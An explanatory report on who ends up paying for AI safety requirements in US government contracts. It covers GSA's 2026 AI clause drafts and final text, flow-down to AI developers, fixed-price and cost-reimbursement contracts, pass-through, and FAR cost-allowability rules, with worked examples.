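# Who Pays for AI Safety Requirements in Public Contracts: Contractors, Shareholders or the Public

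## The costs, the possible payers and the difference between paying first and paying in the end

Government contracts for AI systems increasingly include safety and security duties. A supplier may have to test its system, limit what the system can produce, keep records of its use and report incidents, all of which costs money. US federal agencies committed about $793 billion on contracts of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, from security software to aircraft carriers, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. The firm that pays the engineers can often recover the money from somebody else, so knowing who receives the bill is not enough to establish who pays for the safety duties.

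In a commentary on a draft government contract clause of March 2026, the law firm Baker Botts used the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The company rents access to the tool's language model from an AI developer, on standard terms that it accepted with a click and cannot negotiate. It might then bid for a new contract in which the department also wants safeguards against harmful or unreliable outputs, records of how staff use the model, and a report within days whenever something goes wrong.

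The department is the agency, which buys the tool and writes the requirements. The 200-person company is the prime contractor, the firm that holds the contract with the government and is responsible for everything delivered under it. A subcontractor supplies part of the work to the prime contractor, such as a cloud host that stores the veterans' files. Whether the AI developer is also a subcontractor depends on the wording of the contract. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that under the AI clause of the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, a supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The developer is therefore a subcontractor if the veterans' files go to its servers, but not if the company downloads a published model and runs it on its own machines.

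The distinction matters financially because of the flow-down, a contract term that the prime contractor must impose on its subcontractors. Flow-downs formally move duties, and the cost of meeting them, up the supply chain. But a small customer has little leverage over a developer that offers everyone the same terms, and Baker Botts doubted that such a customer could even confirm what the developer does. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the prime contractor is still responsible under the final GSA clause. The company may have to pay to build around the model whatever it cannot get from the developer.

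### Three kinds of cost

Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a requirement and to prove that it has met it. It comes in three kinds.

Development cost is the spending needed to put the safeguard in place. For the document tool, engineers write a filter that checks the model's answers and a system that records each query. Lawyers compare the contract with the developer's terms, and somebody drafts the incident procedure and trains staff to follow it.

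Upkeep cost is the spending needed to keep the safeguard working. The filter needs new rules because it misses things, someone has to be on call, and the records take up storage. Some upkeep is needed because the company does not control the model. Will reported that contractors under the GSA clause have seven days to give notice of material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails or degrade its performance. A company that rents its model can hardly count on learning of such a change unless it tests the model regularly.

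Complexity cost is the extra work that a safeguard causes elsewhere in the system. For example, once the recording system stores queries about veterans' medical files, the records are themselves sensitive, and the company has to encrypt them, restrict who can read them and delete them when the contract ends. If the developer releases a better model, the company must repeat all its tests before it can switch, so the department uses the older version for some weeks longer. These costs are easy to miss because they tend to appear in the accounts as engineers' hours on other features or, like the delay to an update, produce no invoice and don't appear at all.

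Verification cost is the part of compliance cost that a firm spends on audits, documentation and certification rather than on the safeguards themselves. Firms incur it during development (the first audit) and upkeep (later audits), and it can be high even for a firm whose safeguards were already good.

Who can bear these costs also depends on whether they are one-off or recurring. The company writes its recording system once, but pays for storage every month. A one-off cost mainly makes it harder to enter the market, while a recurring cost has to be counted each time the company works out a price.

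Costs also differ in whether they grow with sales. If a second model checks every document, the cost rises with each document, while the legal review costs the same for one customer as for fifty. Suppose the company spends $300,000 on safeguards before it has sold anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) put the median value of an AI contract at about $1 million in a collection of more than 600 US state contracts. The $300,000 would be 30 percent of the revenue from one contract of that size, but 1 percent of $30 million in sales. The same requirement therefore burdens a small seller much more than a large one, even if both do the same work.

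### Two ways to pay a contractor

The type of contract decides who pays first. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* explains that contract types fall along a range, depending on how they divide the risk of high costs between the contractor and the government.

A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the contractor. If the safeguards for the document tool cost $100,000 more than the company expected, the company bears the extra cost. If its engineers find a cheaper filter, it keeps the saving. *Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, states that the standard form places on the contractor "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs". Some variants let the price move with stated events, such as a rise in wages or material prices, but they do not help a bidder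 that has underestimated its own compliance work. Fixed-price contracts appeal to the government because they give the contractor a strong reason to avoid waste, but they also give it a reason to economise on safeguards whose quality the agency cannot easily check.

A cost-reimbursement contract repays the contractor's permitted, or "allowable", costs and usually adds a fee. Under *Subpart 16.3* of the FAR, the parties estimate the total cost, and a contractor that exceeds this ceiling without approval does so at its own risk. In the common fixed-fee version, the fee stays the same when costs rise, so the company would recover the extra $100,000, provided that it was allowable and under the ceiling, but would earn no additional profit on it. The FAR forbids contracts that pay a percentage of costs as profit, which would reward a firm for spending more. Under a cost-sharing contract, the government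 repays only an agreed portion of the allowable costs and pays no fee. Cost-reimbursement contracts have the opposite weakness to fixed-price ones, since a firm that expects repayment has little reason to look for the cheaper filter.

For a product like the document tool, the department has little choice between the two. *Subpart 16.3* prohibits cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products and services, broadly those that firms also sell outside government. In April 2026 an executive order by President Trump, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed-price contracts the general default. An official who wants another type must now justify it in writing, and the head of the agency must approve it if the contract is worth more than $100 million at the defence department or $10 million at most civilian agencies.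 There are exceptions for research, early development of major systems and emergencies. The rewritten rulebook, *FAR Overhaul*, has the same default. The formal rulemaking was still under way in September 2026, but nearly all agencies had already adopted the overhaul's model texts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

Agencies still reimburse some contractors' costs, however. The White House order puts cost-reimbursement consulting contracts alone at about $120 billion in fiscal year 2024. A firm that builds a custom AI system for an agency may well work under a cost-reimbursement contract. A firm that sells a finished tool almost certainly does not, so it pays for its safeguards first.

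### Incidence and pass-through

Economists say that the incidence of a cost falls on whoever ends up poorer because of it, even if someone else paid the bill first.

Suppose the company wins its fixed-price contract, and the safeguards then cost it $100,000 a year that it had not planned for. The company pays this cost until the contract ends. The department then holds a new competition, in which every bidder knows about the cost. If the company raises its bid by $60,000 a year and still wins, the department pays that part from then on with taxpayers' money. The company or people who deal with it bear the remaining $40,000 a year.

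Pass-through measures this shift as the change in price divided by the change in cost that caused it, which here is 60 percent. At zero the seller absorbs the whole cost, and at 100 percent the buyer pays all of it. The contract type fixes the price for a few years at most. Over a longer period, who bears the cost depends on how the bidders compete.

An agency that pays first can also pass the cost on to others. Suppose the department reimburses a contractor in full but has a fixed budget for software. It may then buy fewer licences, so some veterans wait longer for a decision on their claims. Those veterans bear the cost even though taxes have not risen.

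Incidence is hard to observe because it depends on what would have happened without the requirement. A contractor may say that it absorbed the cost, and an agency may say that it got the safeguards for free. Both could be sincere, but invoices alone can't show whether either is right. That takes evidence of how prices, profits and the number of bidders changed when the requirement took effect, preferably compared with similar contracts that it did not affect.

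### The people behind the words "public" and "shareholders"

"The public pays" can mean three things, and they call for different remedies.

Taxpayers pay when the government reimburses a cost, accepts a higher bid or funds a safeguard directly. They also lose a little when a contractor absorbs the cost, because a profitable firm deducts its compliance spending and so pays less tax.

Customers pay when a firm recovers the cost through the prices it charges outside government. If the company also sells the same version of its tool to hospitals, the hospitals may pay for safeguards that the department asked for. They also get the safeguards, which may or may not be worth the money to them. Households that buy electricity from a regulated utility are customers in this sense too.

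The third group is the people exposed to harm if the safeguard is missing. A veteran bears a cost if a claim fails because the tool misread a file, or if their medical records leak. These veterans are not parties to the contract, and no compliance budget includes their losses. If only spending on safeguards is counted, omitting a safeguard will always look like the cheapest option.

Shareholders own the firm and bear whatever part of the cost comes out of profit. In a company of 200 people, they may be the founders and some of the staff. In a large listed company, they include pension funds, so part of a lost dividend reaches people who are saving for retirement. These people also pay taxes, so shareholders and taxpayers overlap. It still matters which group bears a cost, because wealthier households own a disproportionate share of all stock.

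Workers may also bear part of the cost. A firm whose margin has shrunk can hold back pay rises or leave posts empty. How far it can do so depends on what other jobs its staff could get. An engineer with two other job offers can refuse such terms more easily than a clerk with none.

### The routes a cost can take

From the moment an agency considers a safety requirement, the cost can take six routes. Most real cases combine several of them.

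1. The government reimburses the contractor. Taxpayers bear the cost, as long as the contract is of the right type and the cost is allowable.
2. Firms bid higher. The agency pays through the price, and if the firms also raise their commercial prices, so do their other customers.
3. The contractor leaves its price alone and earns a lower profit. The loss falls on its owners, and some of it perhaps on its workers.
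4. The firm withdraws from bidding. It escapes the cost, and the agency has to choose among fewer sellers, possibly at a higher price or for a worse product. Baker Botts warned of this in its commentary on the March 2026 draft: AI companies that earn only a fraction of their revenue from the government might find the terms uneconomic and leave the field to less capable vendors. That was a forecast about a text that GSA has since replaced, and no evidence that anyone left.
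5. A public body subsidises the safeguard outside the contract, for instance with a grant or a free testing service. Taxpayers pay here as well, although nothing shows in the contract price.
6. Nobody provides the safeguard. The supplier may promise it and fail to deliver, or the agency may never ask. The second seems to be common in US states. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 3.0 percent of the provisions addressed cybersecurity, 5.3 percent transparency, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability. A count of provisions cannot show how strict each one is, and a single well-written clause might do a lot. But where a contract has no such clause, the supplier saves the compliance cost and the people exposed to harm carry the risk.

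## What AI safety requirements make a contractor do, and what that costs

The cost of AI safety duties in a government contract depends heavily on their wording. GSA published two drafts of its AI clause in 2026 before settling on a final text, and each version would have required different work from the 200-person company with the document tool.

### Two drafts and a final text

In March 2026, GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft applied to every contract for AI capabilities and to any AI that a contractor merely used while doing the work. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies use to order common products and services. Baker Botts noted that sellers would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place on the schedule. After industry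 objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA published the second draft for public comment in the Federal Register in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It covered only large language models used to process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described two exemptions, one for models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors and one for models incidental to what the agency was buying.

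GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Will reported that contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, could use the clause at once. They could also add it to existing contracts, which raises the question of whether the price of those contracts should change. The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, published on 13 October, GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

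The final clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or document tool, in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data. It generally doesn't apply to a consultancy whose staff use a chatbot internally to draft reports. Such a firm faced the full list of duties under the first draft but now faces almost none of them.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
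|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider's compliance | Contractor exercises due diligence; duties depend on the supplier's role | Contractor uses best efforts; duties pass to suppliers that handle government data |
| Notice of violations | No general duty, but 72 hours for security incidents | 72 hours for any known violation | 72 hours for a material violation |
| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
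| Removal of a rejected system | Contractor pays reasonable costs, without a ceiling | Contractor pays up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Contractor pays up to 25 percent of the affected order |

### Keeping government data separate

Both drafts required contractors to keep government data "logically segregated" from other customers' data. Software can do this, so a contractor doesn't need to buy separate machines. The contractor has to label each file as government data, encrypt it or restrict access to it, and make sure that a query from another customer, such as a hospital, can never retrieve it. The March draft also called for continuous monitoring for intruders, which adds a cost for as long as the contract lasts.

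GSA also wanted "eyes off" handling. The March version let staff read government data only where strictly necessary, and they had to log and justify each occasion. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the more technical June version called for automated controls that would keep staff from seeing the data in normal operation, and for logs that tracked the processing without recording the content. They advised contractors to check whether their systems could do this and to budget for changes.

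The added complexity slows repairs. If the tool misreads a claim form, an engineer would normally open the form to find out why. Under strict eyes-off rules, the engineer has to work from the logs or ask the department to reproduce the error with an invented form, so a repair that used to take an hour may take days. The final text seems to soften this, as Will reported that it lets providers of technical support, security and maintenance access government data, but only as far as their work requires.

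Deleting data at the end of the contract is also difficult. The June draft required the contractor to delete every copy, including backups, and to certify this in writing. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that cloud providers keep backups on fixed cycles, which a customer can't cut short. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software firms, found a possible contradiction with the requirement to preserve evidence from a security incident for at least 90 days. A firm that suffered an incident shortly before its contract ended might have to keep data and delete it at the same time. Unless the clause says which duty comes first, every contractor has to pay a lawyer to work it out.

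Both drafts also gave the government exclusive use of anything the contractor developed specifically for it. If a company built a special filter for the department, it could not sell the same filter to hospitals, so it would have to recover the whole cost from the department or accept a lower profit. The March draft exempted work that a firm had done before the contract or did independently of it. That gives a firm good reason to build its safeguards for all its customers first and offer them to the government afterwards.

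### Reporting violations and changes

All three versions set deadlines for reporting problems to the government. Under both drafts, a contractor had to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering a security incident. It also had to file a form with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and send daily updates until the incident was resolved.

The June draft added a 72-hour deadline for reporting any known violation of the clause itself, which, read literally, included a missed paperwork deadline. The final text covers only material violations. The company still needs a procedure for deciding within three days whether a fault is a material violation, and people who can decide over a weekend. In a firm of this size, those people are probably one of the founders and an outside lawyer.

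Some of this work duplicates existing requirements. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that contractors may already have to report the same incident to CISA and under both defence department rules and FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation scheme for cloud services. Each scheme has its own triggers and deadlines. A second report on the same incident adds to the verification cost without making data safer, unless it reaches an office that the first would have missed.

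Changes to the model are more difficult to report because software changes all the time. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before any planned material change and to give the department access to the replacement model alongside the old one before the switch. The March draft required a reasonable effort to offer such an overlap, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. The overlap lets the department check that the new model correctly reads the forms that the old one could read. But the company has to run and support two models at once, and it may not be able to keep the old one available if the developer wants to retire it.

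The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operational integrity of the contract. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that contractors would then have to report hundreds or thousands of changes a day, because even a mistyped command can bring down a service and automated tools adjust computing capacity several times an hour. That is a fair reading of the word "could". In the final text, the seven-day notice applies only to a "material change that materially increases" bias or has a comparable effect. Contractors should therefore have few notices to write, but they still have to test for such changes.

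### Documentation and government testing

Both drafts called for "existing commercial documentation" on how a system makes decisions, how its developer tests it and what biases and limitations it has. The word "existing" means the contractor doesn't have to write new reports, and the June draft also exempted source code, trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). But both drafts also covered any other information that the government needed to monitor the system, and a company that rents its model from a developer doesn't have the developer's test records.

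The March draft also required the system to summarise the steps between a question and its answer, including why it chose a particular model and which sources it used, with links and excerpts. Many products would have to add this feature. Engineers at the 200-person company can record the passages their own software retrieves from a veteran's file, but they can't record what happens inside the developer's model unless the developer exposes it.

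GSA's March draft also required contractors to supply tools that would let the government run its own benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, automatically on the live system. The contractor would have to build this interface once and keep it working after every update. Taxpayers would pay for designing the tests, so the two sides would share the cost of verification. The draft did not specify who would pay for the test queries. If the contractor pays the developer for each query, a benchmark of several thousand documents could add a noticeable cost.

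GSA did not have to show contractors its tests. The Association for Competitive Technology objected that firms could not know in advance whether they would pass, and would raise their prices to cover the risk. It conceded that firms might build models to pass a known test, and proposed that the government publish only a general description of its benchmarks when it signs the contract. This seems sensible because bidders could estimate their risk without seeing the questions. The final text keeps the government's right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

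Not every duty in the drafts made the AI safer. Both drafts prohibited a model from refusing a government request because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies, although neither required retraining. Baker Botts interpreted this as targeting safety filters, usage restrictions and the standing instructions that developers give their models. Developers often add refusals in areas where a model answers unreliably, so a contractor that removed them might then violate the same clause's requirement for truthful answers. Removing safeguards would also add complexity, because the company would have to maintain and test a separate government version of its tool. If it also sold in Europe, it might be unable to use that version there, because the EU's AI Act requires safeguards against harmful outputs in high-risk systems.

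### Portability

Portability means the department can take its data and move to another supplier. Under the June draft, the contractor had to let the department export data in open or standard formats, describe the data's structure well enough for another system to use it, and provide tools for the move. For the document tool, most of the cost is building the export function once, but engineers have to revise it whenever they change how the tool stores its records. The cost is higher for large business platforms where the language model is only one part. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement feared that the makers of these platforms would have to take apart the architecture and disclose trade secrets about how the parts fit together.

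The same draft barred additional costs that would "materially impair" the government's ability to move its data. The association complained that contractors would have to do non-standard export work for free. That somewhat overstates the restriction, since a modest fee would hardly impair a move. A bidder that knows it can't charge for export at the end of a contract can also raise its price at the start. Portability may save the government money later, because a department that can leave easily can negotiate a renewal from a stronger position.

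### How flow-down works

Under the final text, the company has to check on its suppliers as well as on itself. It would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The company lists everyone who supplies something for the contract and asks which of them process, transmit or handle government data, and so count as subcontractors.
2. It picks out the suppliers that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the language model, and writes the relevant duties into their contracts.
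3. It collects attestations, which are signed statements that a supplier has implemented the requirements.
4. It keeps a record of its own checks, so that it can show that it used its best efforts to choose and oversee these suppliers.
5. If it learns of a material violation, it notifies the contracting officer within 72 hours.

The procedure is likely to fail at the second step, when a company with 200 employees asks a large AI developer to change its standard terms. The three versions of the clause treat this failure differently.

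In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for its provider's compliance, whatever the provider had agreed to. The law firm Baker Botts warned that a company might be liable under the False Claims Act if it vouched for a developer it could not check. The Act allows triple damages and a penalty for each false invoice. An employee who knows of a violation can bring such a case, and whistleblowers brought 1,297 new ones in fiscal year 2025. The government would have to prove that the violation was material to its decision to pay, and Baker Botts acknowledged that courts set a demanding standard for this.

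The June draft divided suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties, and a supplier with several roles had the duties of each. It allowed the contractor to rely either on flow-down or on attestations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither option would work, because the major developers don't negotiate their terms and don't sign statements for individual customers. BSA, a software industry group, raised the same problem, saying that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to developers.

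The Coalition proposed two remedies. GSA could accept documents that developers already publish, such as security certificates and FedRAMP files, or it could negotiate government terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of accepted models. Direct negotiation would move the cost of negotiating to taxpayers, but it would probably also reduce the total, since GSA would negotiate once with each developer and has far more leverage than a small contractor.

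Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that larger companies disagreed about who should carry the duties. Nvidia argued that they should not fall on the publisher of an open model, who may never see government data. Palantir argued that they should not fall on a platform provider for models it does not control, and called on GSA to withdraw the rule. Both companies were asking GSA to shift a cost away from them. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but if GSA had accepted both, only the government would have been responsible for a downloaded model on someone else's platform.

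GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument when it tied suppliers' duties to the handling of government data. The prime contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers. That standard should help a small company that asked the developer for better terms, was refused and kept the correspondence. Contracting officers, and perhaps eventually the courts, will have to decide how much effort is enough.

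The company could also avoid the negotiation and its legal cost by running a published model on its own machines. It then has to pay for the machines and their upkeep, and do the security work and monitoring that the developer would otherwise have done.

Open models raised a separate question about foreign influence. The June draft ruled out core components from entities under the influence of adversary governments. It called for a risk-based approach that considered ownership, control, hosting and security, and did not require background investigations. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that firms could not investigate everyone who had contributed to an open-source project. It cited the government's prices for background investigations, $420 for a secret clearance and $5,410 for top secret. At the lower price, checking a project with 500 contributors would cost $210,000.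 Under the final text, contractors don't have to pass down the foreign-control terms for open-source components or for models released with their code and data as well as their weights. Models released with only their weights are not exempt.

### Who pays to remove a rejected system

An AI system is expensive to remove once a department depends on it. The department may have to move its records, install a replacement and retrain its staff. The clause's term for these expenses is "decommissioning costs".

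Under the March draft, the contractor had to pay them if the agency ended the contract because the system violated the "Unbiased AI Principles". These principles, which follow from a July 2025 presidential order, required a model to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. The draft did not cap the amount and, as Crowell & Moring pointed out, gave the contractor no time to fix the problem and no right to know the reasons.

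In June, GSA made the contractor liable only if it failed to correct the fault after written notice. The government also had to explain the basis of its decision. GSA capped the liability at a percentage of the contract's value but left the percentage blank for each contracting officer to fill in. Letson and colleagues called the blank a critical open issue. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that bidders could not evaluate a risk whose size they would learn only at the award. It asked for a standard cap and a fixed period for repairs, such as 30 or 60 days.

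The final text caps the contractor's payment at 25 percent of the value of the affected order. Suppose the document tool is a $1 million order and removing it costs the department $400,000. Under the March draft, the company would have paid the full $400,000 if the costs were reasonable. Under the June draft, assuming this order was the whole contract, it would have paid $100,000 if the contracting officer had set the cap at 10 percent, and the full $400,000 if the cap was 50 percent. Under the final text, it pays $250,000 and taxpayers pay the other $150,000.

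A known ceiling also makes the risk easier to include in a bid. If the company puts the chance of such a termination at 2 percent, its expected loss is $5,000 with the ceiling and $8,000 without it. That difference is trivial for a large company. But a small company can't average its losses over hundreds of contracts, and an unexpected bill for $400,000 might ruin it, so it would either want much more than $8,000 to accept that risk or not bid.

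The ceiling covers only the cost of removal. If the government suspends the model, a contractor that charges by use also loses revenue for as long as the suspension lasts. The final text no longer ties the length of the suspension to the repair of a performance problem. Neither draft made the contractor pay for removal when an agency gave up a system for its own reasons, such as a budget cut, so the taxpayer pays in that case.

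### Industry's objections and the replies

The trade associations said the clause would raise prices and drive sellers away. Their members would bear at least part of the cost at first, so the associations had an interest in describing it as large.

The Association for Competitive Technology made the most detailed case. Its typical member has fewer than ten developers, no in-house lawyer and no compliance staff. The association argued that a single outside review of the flow-down terms could use up a meaningful share of such a firm's profit on a government contract. It predicted that the clause would price out many small firms, leave the market to a few large companies and so raise what the government pays. The first argument is convincing because the cost of a legal review doesn't grow with sales. The prediction about prices is less certain because it depends on how many bidders remain,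 which the association didn't estimate.

It also asked for plain-language guidance, standard flow-down wording and a contact point for small firms. These would cost the government little and save hundreds of companies from each paying for the same legal advice. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens.

These comments concern the June draft, and GSA has since dropped several of the disputed terms. One was the absolute requirement that a model "must be truthful". The Coalition had argued that no existing model could meet it, because all of them sometimes make factual errors. The final text instead requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quoted the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, as seeing many improvements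 in the final text but also "several areas that could hamper technology companies" that want to sell to the public sector.

Civil-society groups worried mainly about political pressure on AI companies and about data protection. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final text a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data, but thought officials might still use the accuracy terms to coerce vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported tests for bias but worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. That ambiguity also creates costs for contractors, because they can't design for a standard they don't understand.

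GSA replied that it was using the comments to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", clarify obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. The narrower scope and the materiality threshold for reporting violations support this claim. GSA gave no figure for the savings in its statement.

### What the cost figures include and leave out

The Association for Competitive Technology supported its argument with figures from older security schemes. It said a FedRAMP authorisation costs between $250,000 and several million dollars, depending on how sensitive the system is, and that upkeep often exceeds $50,000 a year. It also cited the defence department's estimates for its CMMC cybersecurity certification, which start at about $6,000 a year for a small firm that assesses itself.

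FedRAMP publishes no official cost figures, according to the association. The example it gave for the range was a web page by Vanta, which sells compliance software and so benefits if firms expect compliance to be expensive. The range is also too wide to help a particular bidder much.

Even the low-end cost would be a heavy burden for a small seller. A $250,000 authorisation followed by four years of upkeep at $50,000 a year comes to $450,000, or 45 percent of the revenue from a single five-year, $1 million contract.

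The FedRAMP range is too high an estimate for the GSA clause in some respects and too low in others. A firm that already has an authorisation doesn't pay for it again because of the clause, and it can probably reuse much of its access control, encryption and monitoring to meet the data-separation duty. Many of its commercial customers may want these safeguards anyway. The clause's cost is only what the firm wouldn't have spent without it.

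However, a FedRAMP authorisation covers the security of a cloud service, not whether a language model reads a claim form correctly. The range therefore leaves out the tests the company needs to notice when its rented model gets worse. It also leaves out the costs of negotiating with the developer, running two models side by side, and slower repairs under the eyes-off rules, as well as the risk of having to pay for removal.

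## When the government reimburses compliance costs

A contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract can charge many of these expenses to the government. How much it recovers depends on the cost principles, a set of accounting rules in Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). These rules matter a great deal to a firm that builds custom AI systems for agencies but little to the 200-person company, which sells its document tool at a fixed price.

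### What makes a cost allowable

Subpart 31.2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets five tests for an allowable cost. The cost must be reasonable, and it must be allocable, which broadly means that the contract benefits from it. It must also follow the applicable accounting standards, agree with the terms of the contract and stay within the FAR's limits on particular kinds of cost. Those limits exclude lobbying, alcohol and most fines.

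A cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would have spent as much. If the contracting officer challenges a cost, the contractor has to prove that it was reasonable. Among other factors, the officer must weigh the firm's responsibility to its customers, its employees and "the public at large", which favours a firm that tests its AI model more thoroughly than the contract requires. But the officer must also weigh any significant departure from the firm's established practices, which could count against a firm that suddenly triples its testing budget.

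The FAR's list of selected costs has no entry for AI safety. Spending on it can still be allowable, but the contracting officer has to judge it by the general tests and the most similar item on the list. If a clause requires a safeguard, that largely establishes that the contractor needed it, but not how much it should have cost. A careful firm would ask for an advance agreement on unusual costs before incurring them. Reimbursement isn't guaranteed even for allowable costs, and the defence department declined to promise that it would reimburse contractors for CMMC certification.

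The contractor also needs records, because the officer may refuse a cost that the firm can't document. This makes complexity costs harder to recover. If a new filter forces engineers to spend three days retesting an unrelated feature, the firm can recover those hours only if the timesheets show what the engineers were doing. If a delayed update loses the firm a customer, the government doesn't reimburse the lost sale, because it isn't an expense.

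Costs further up the supply chain are even harder to identify. A subcontractor with its own cost-reimbursement contract has to meet the same tests, but an AI developer that rents out its model at a list price does not. The prime contractor's bill then shows a subscription fee, but not how much of it paid for safety work.

### Direct costs, overhead and a worked example

A direct cost belongs to one contract. If an agency orders a special filter for its own system, the firm charges the engineers' hours to that contract. An indirect cost, or overhead, pays for something that serves several contracts or the whole business, such as a security team or a company-wide testing laboratory. The firm pools these costs and spreads them across its work in proportion to a measure of activity, called the allocation base.

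Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on safeguards that protect all its products, and spreads that cost over a base of $40 million in other costs. The overhead rate for the safeguards is $2 million divided by $40 million, or 5 percent, so the firm adds five cents of safeguard cost to each contract for every dollar of that contract's costs in the base.

| Type of work | Share of the base | Safeguard cost assigned to it | How the firm can recover it |
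|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement contracts | $16 million | $0.8 million | At once, from the government |
| Fixed-price contracts already signed | $14 million | $0.7 million | Not until the next bids |
| Commercial sales | $10 million | $0.5 million | Only if the market accepts higher prices |

The firm bills the $0.8 million during the year at a provisional rate, which the government later audits and corrects. The $0.7 million comes out of the firm's profit until the fixed-price contracts end. It can then include the future cost of running the safeguards in its next bids, but it can't recover the cost of past years. Whether it recovers the $0.5 million from its private customers depends on what they could buy elsewhere.

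The Federal Acquisition Regulation prohibits the firm from charging the whole pool to government contracts by leaving its commercial work out of the base. Everything that belongs in the base must bear its proportional share, whether or not the government is paying for it. The firm also cannot charge a cost directly to one contract while treating the same kind of cost as overhead elsewhere. Otherwise, it could charge safeguards directly to the agencies that reimburse it and include them in overhead for its other customers.

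The government's share can still change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the firm's commercial work falls by half, its base shrinks to $35 million and the rate rises to about 5.7 percent. The same $16 million of cost-reimbursement work is then charged about $914,000, so taxpayers pay $114,000 more for the same safeguards.

Changing the contract type can have a larger effect. According to the law firm Covington, the White House order of April 2026 gave each agency 90 days to review its ten largest contracts that were not fixed-price, and to renegotiate them where practicable. If half of this firm's cost-reimbursement work became fixed-price, its automatic recovery would fall from $0.8 million to $0.4 million. The firm could ask for the other $0.4 million in the new price, because it already knows about that cost, but it would have to absorb any later increase.

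### What the rewrite of the rulebook changes

The rewrite has barely changed the tests. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 31*, Koses told GSA's purchasing staff that the new text keeps most of the old content because that content implements appropriations law. Editors cut more than 1,300 words, mainly to remove repetition and make the language plainer. GSA immediately applied the new text to all its purchases, and the defence department also uses it. The formal rule is further behind. By late September 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, had begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings, but neither of the batches it had published included Part 31.

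Changes elsewhere in the rulebook will probably affect more money. On 1 July 2026 the council revised Part 16, on contract types, to carry out the White House order (*FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52*, 2026). In *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, Wiley expected the biggest effects on contractors in that batch to come from Part 12, which reduces the requirements for commercial purchases, and Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts. The definition of an allowable cost may therefore stay the same but apply to fewer of a firm's contracts.

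### Contracts that share an overrun

Between full reimbursement and a fixed price, the parties can agree to split any difference between the expected and the actual cost. A fixed-price incentive contract does this with four numbers: a target cost, a target profit, a share ratio and a ceiling price. A cost-sharing contract, by contrast, divides the cost from the first dollar. The payment formula for an incentive contract is:

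Price = actual cost + target profit + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost), up to the ceiling price.

A contract for a custom AI system might set a target cost of $10 million, a target profit of $1 million and a ceiling price of $12 million. The government would bear 60 percent of any overrun and the contractor 40 percent.

| Actual cost | Price the government pays | Contractor's profit |
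|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $10.4 million | $1.4 million |
| $10 million | $11 million | $1 million |
| $11 million | $11.6 million | $0.6 million |
| $12 million | $12 million | $0 |
| $13 million | $12 million | −$1 million |

If safeguards cost $1 million more than planned, the price rises by $600,000 and the contractor's profit falls by $400,000. The share ratio, not the market, therefore sets pass-through within the contract at 60 percent. Sharing ends when the actual cost reaches about $11.67 million, where the formula gives the ceiling price of $12 million. Beyond that point, the contractor pays every additional dollar, as it would under an ordinary fixed-price contract.

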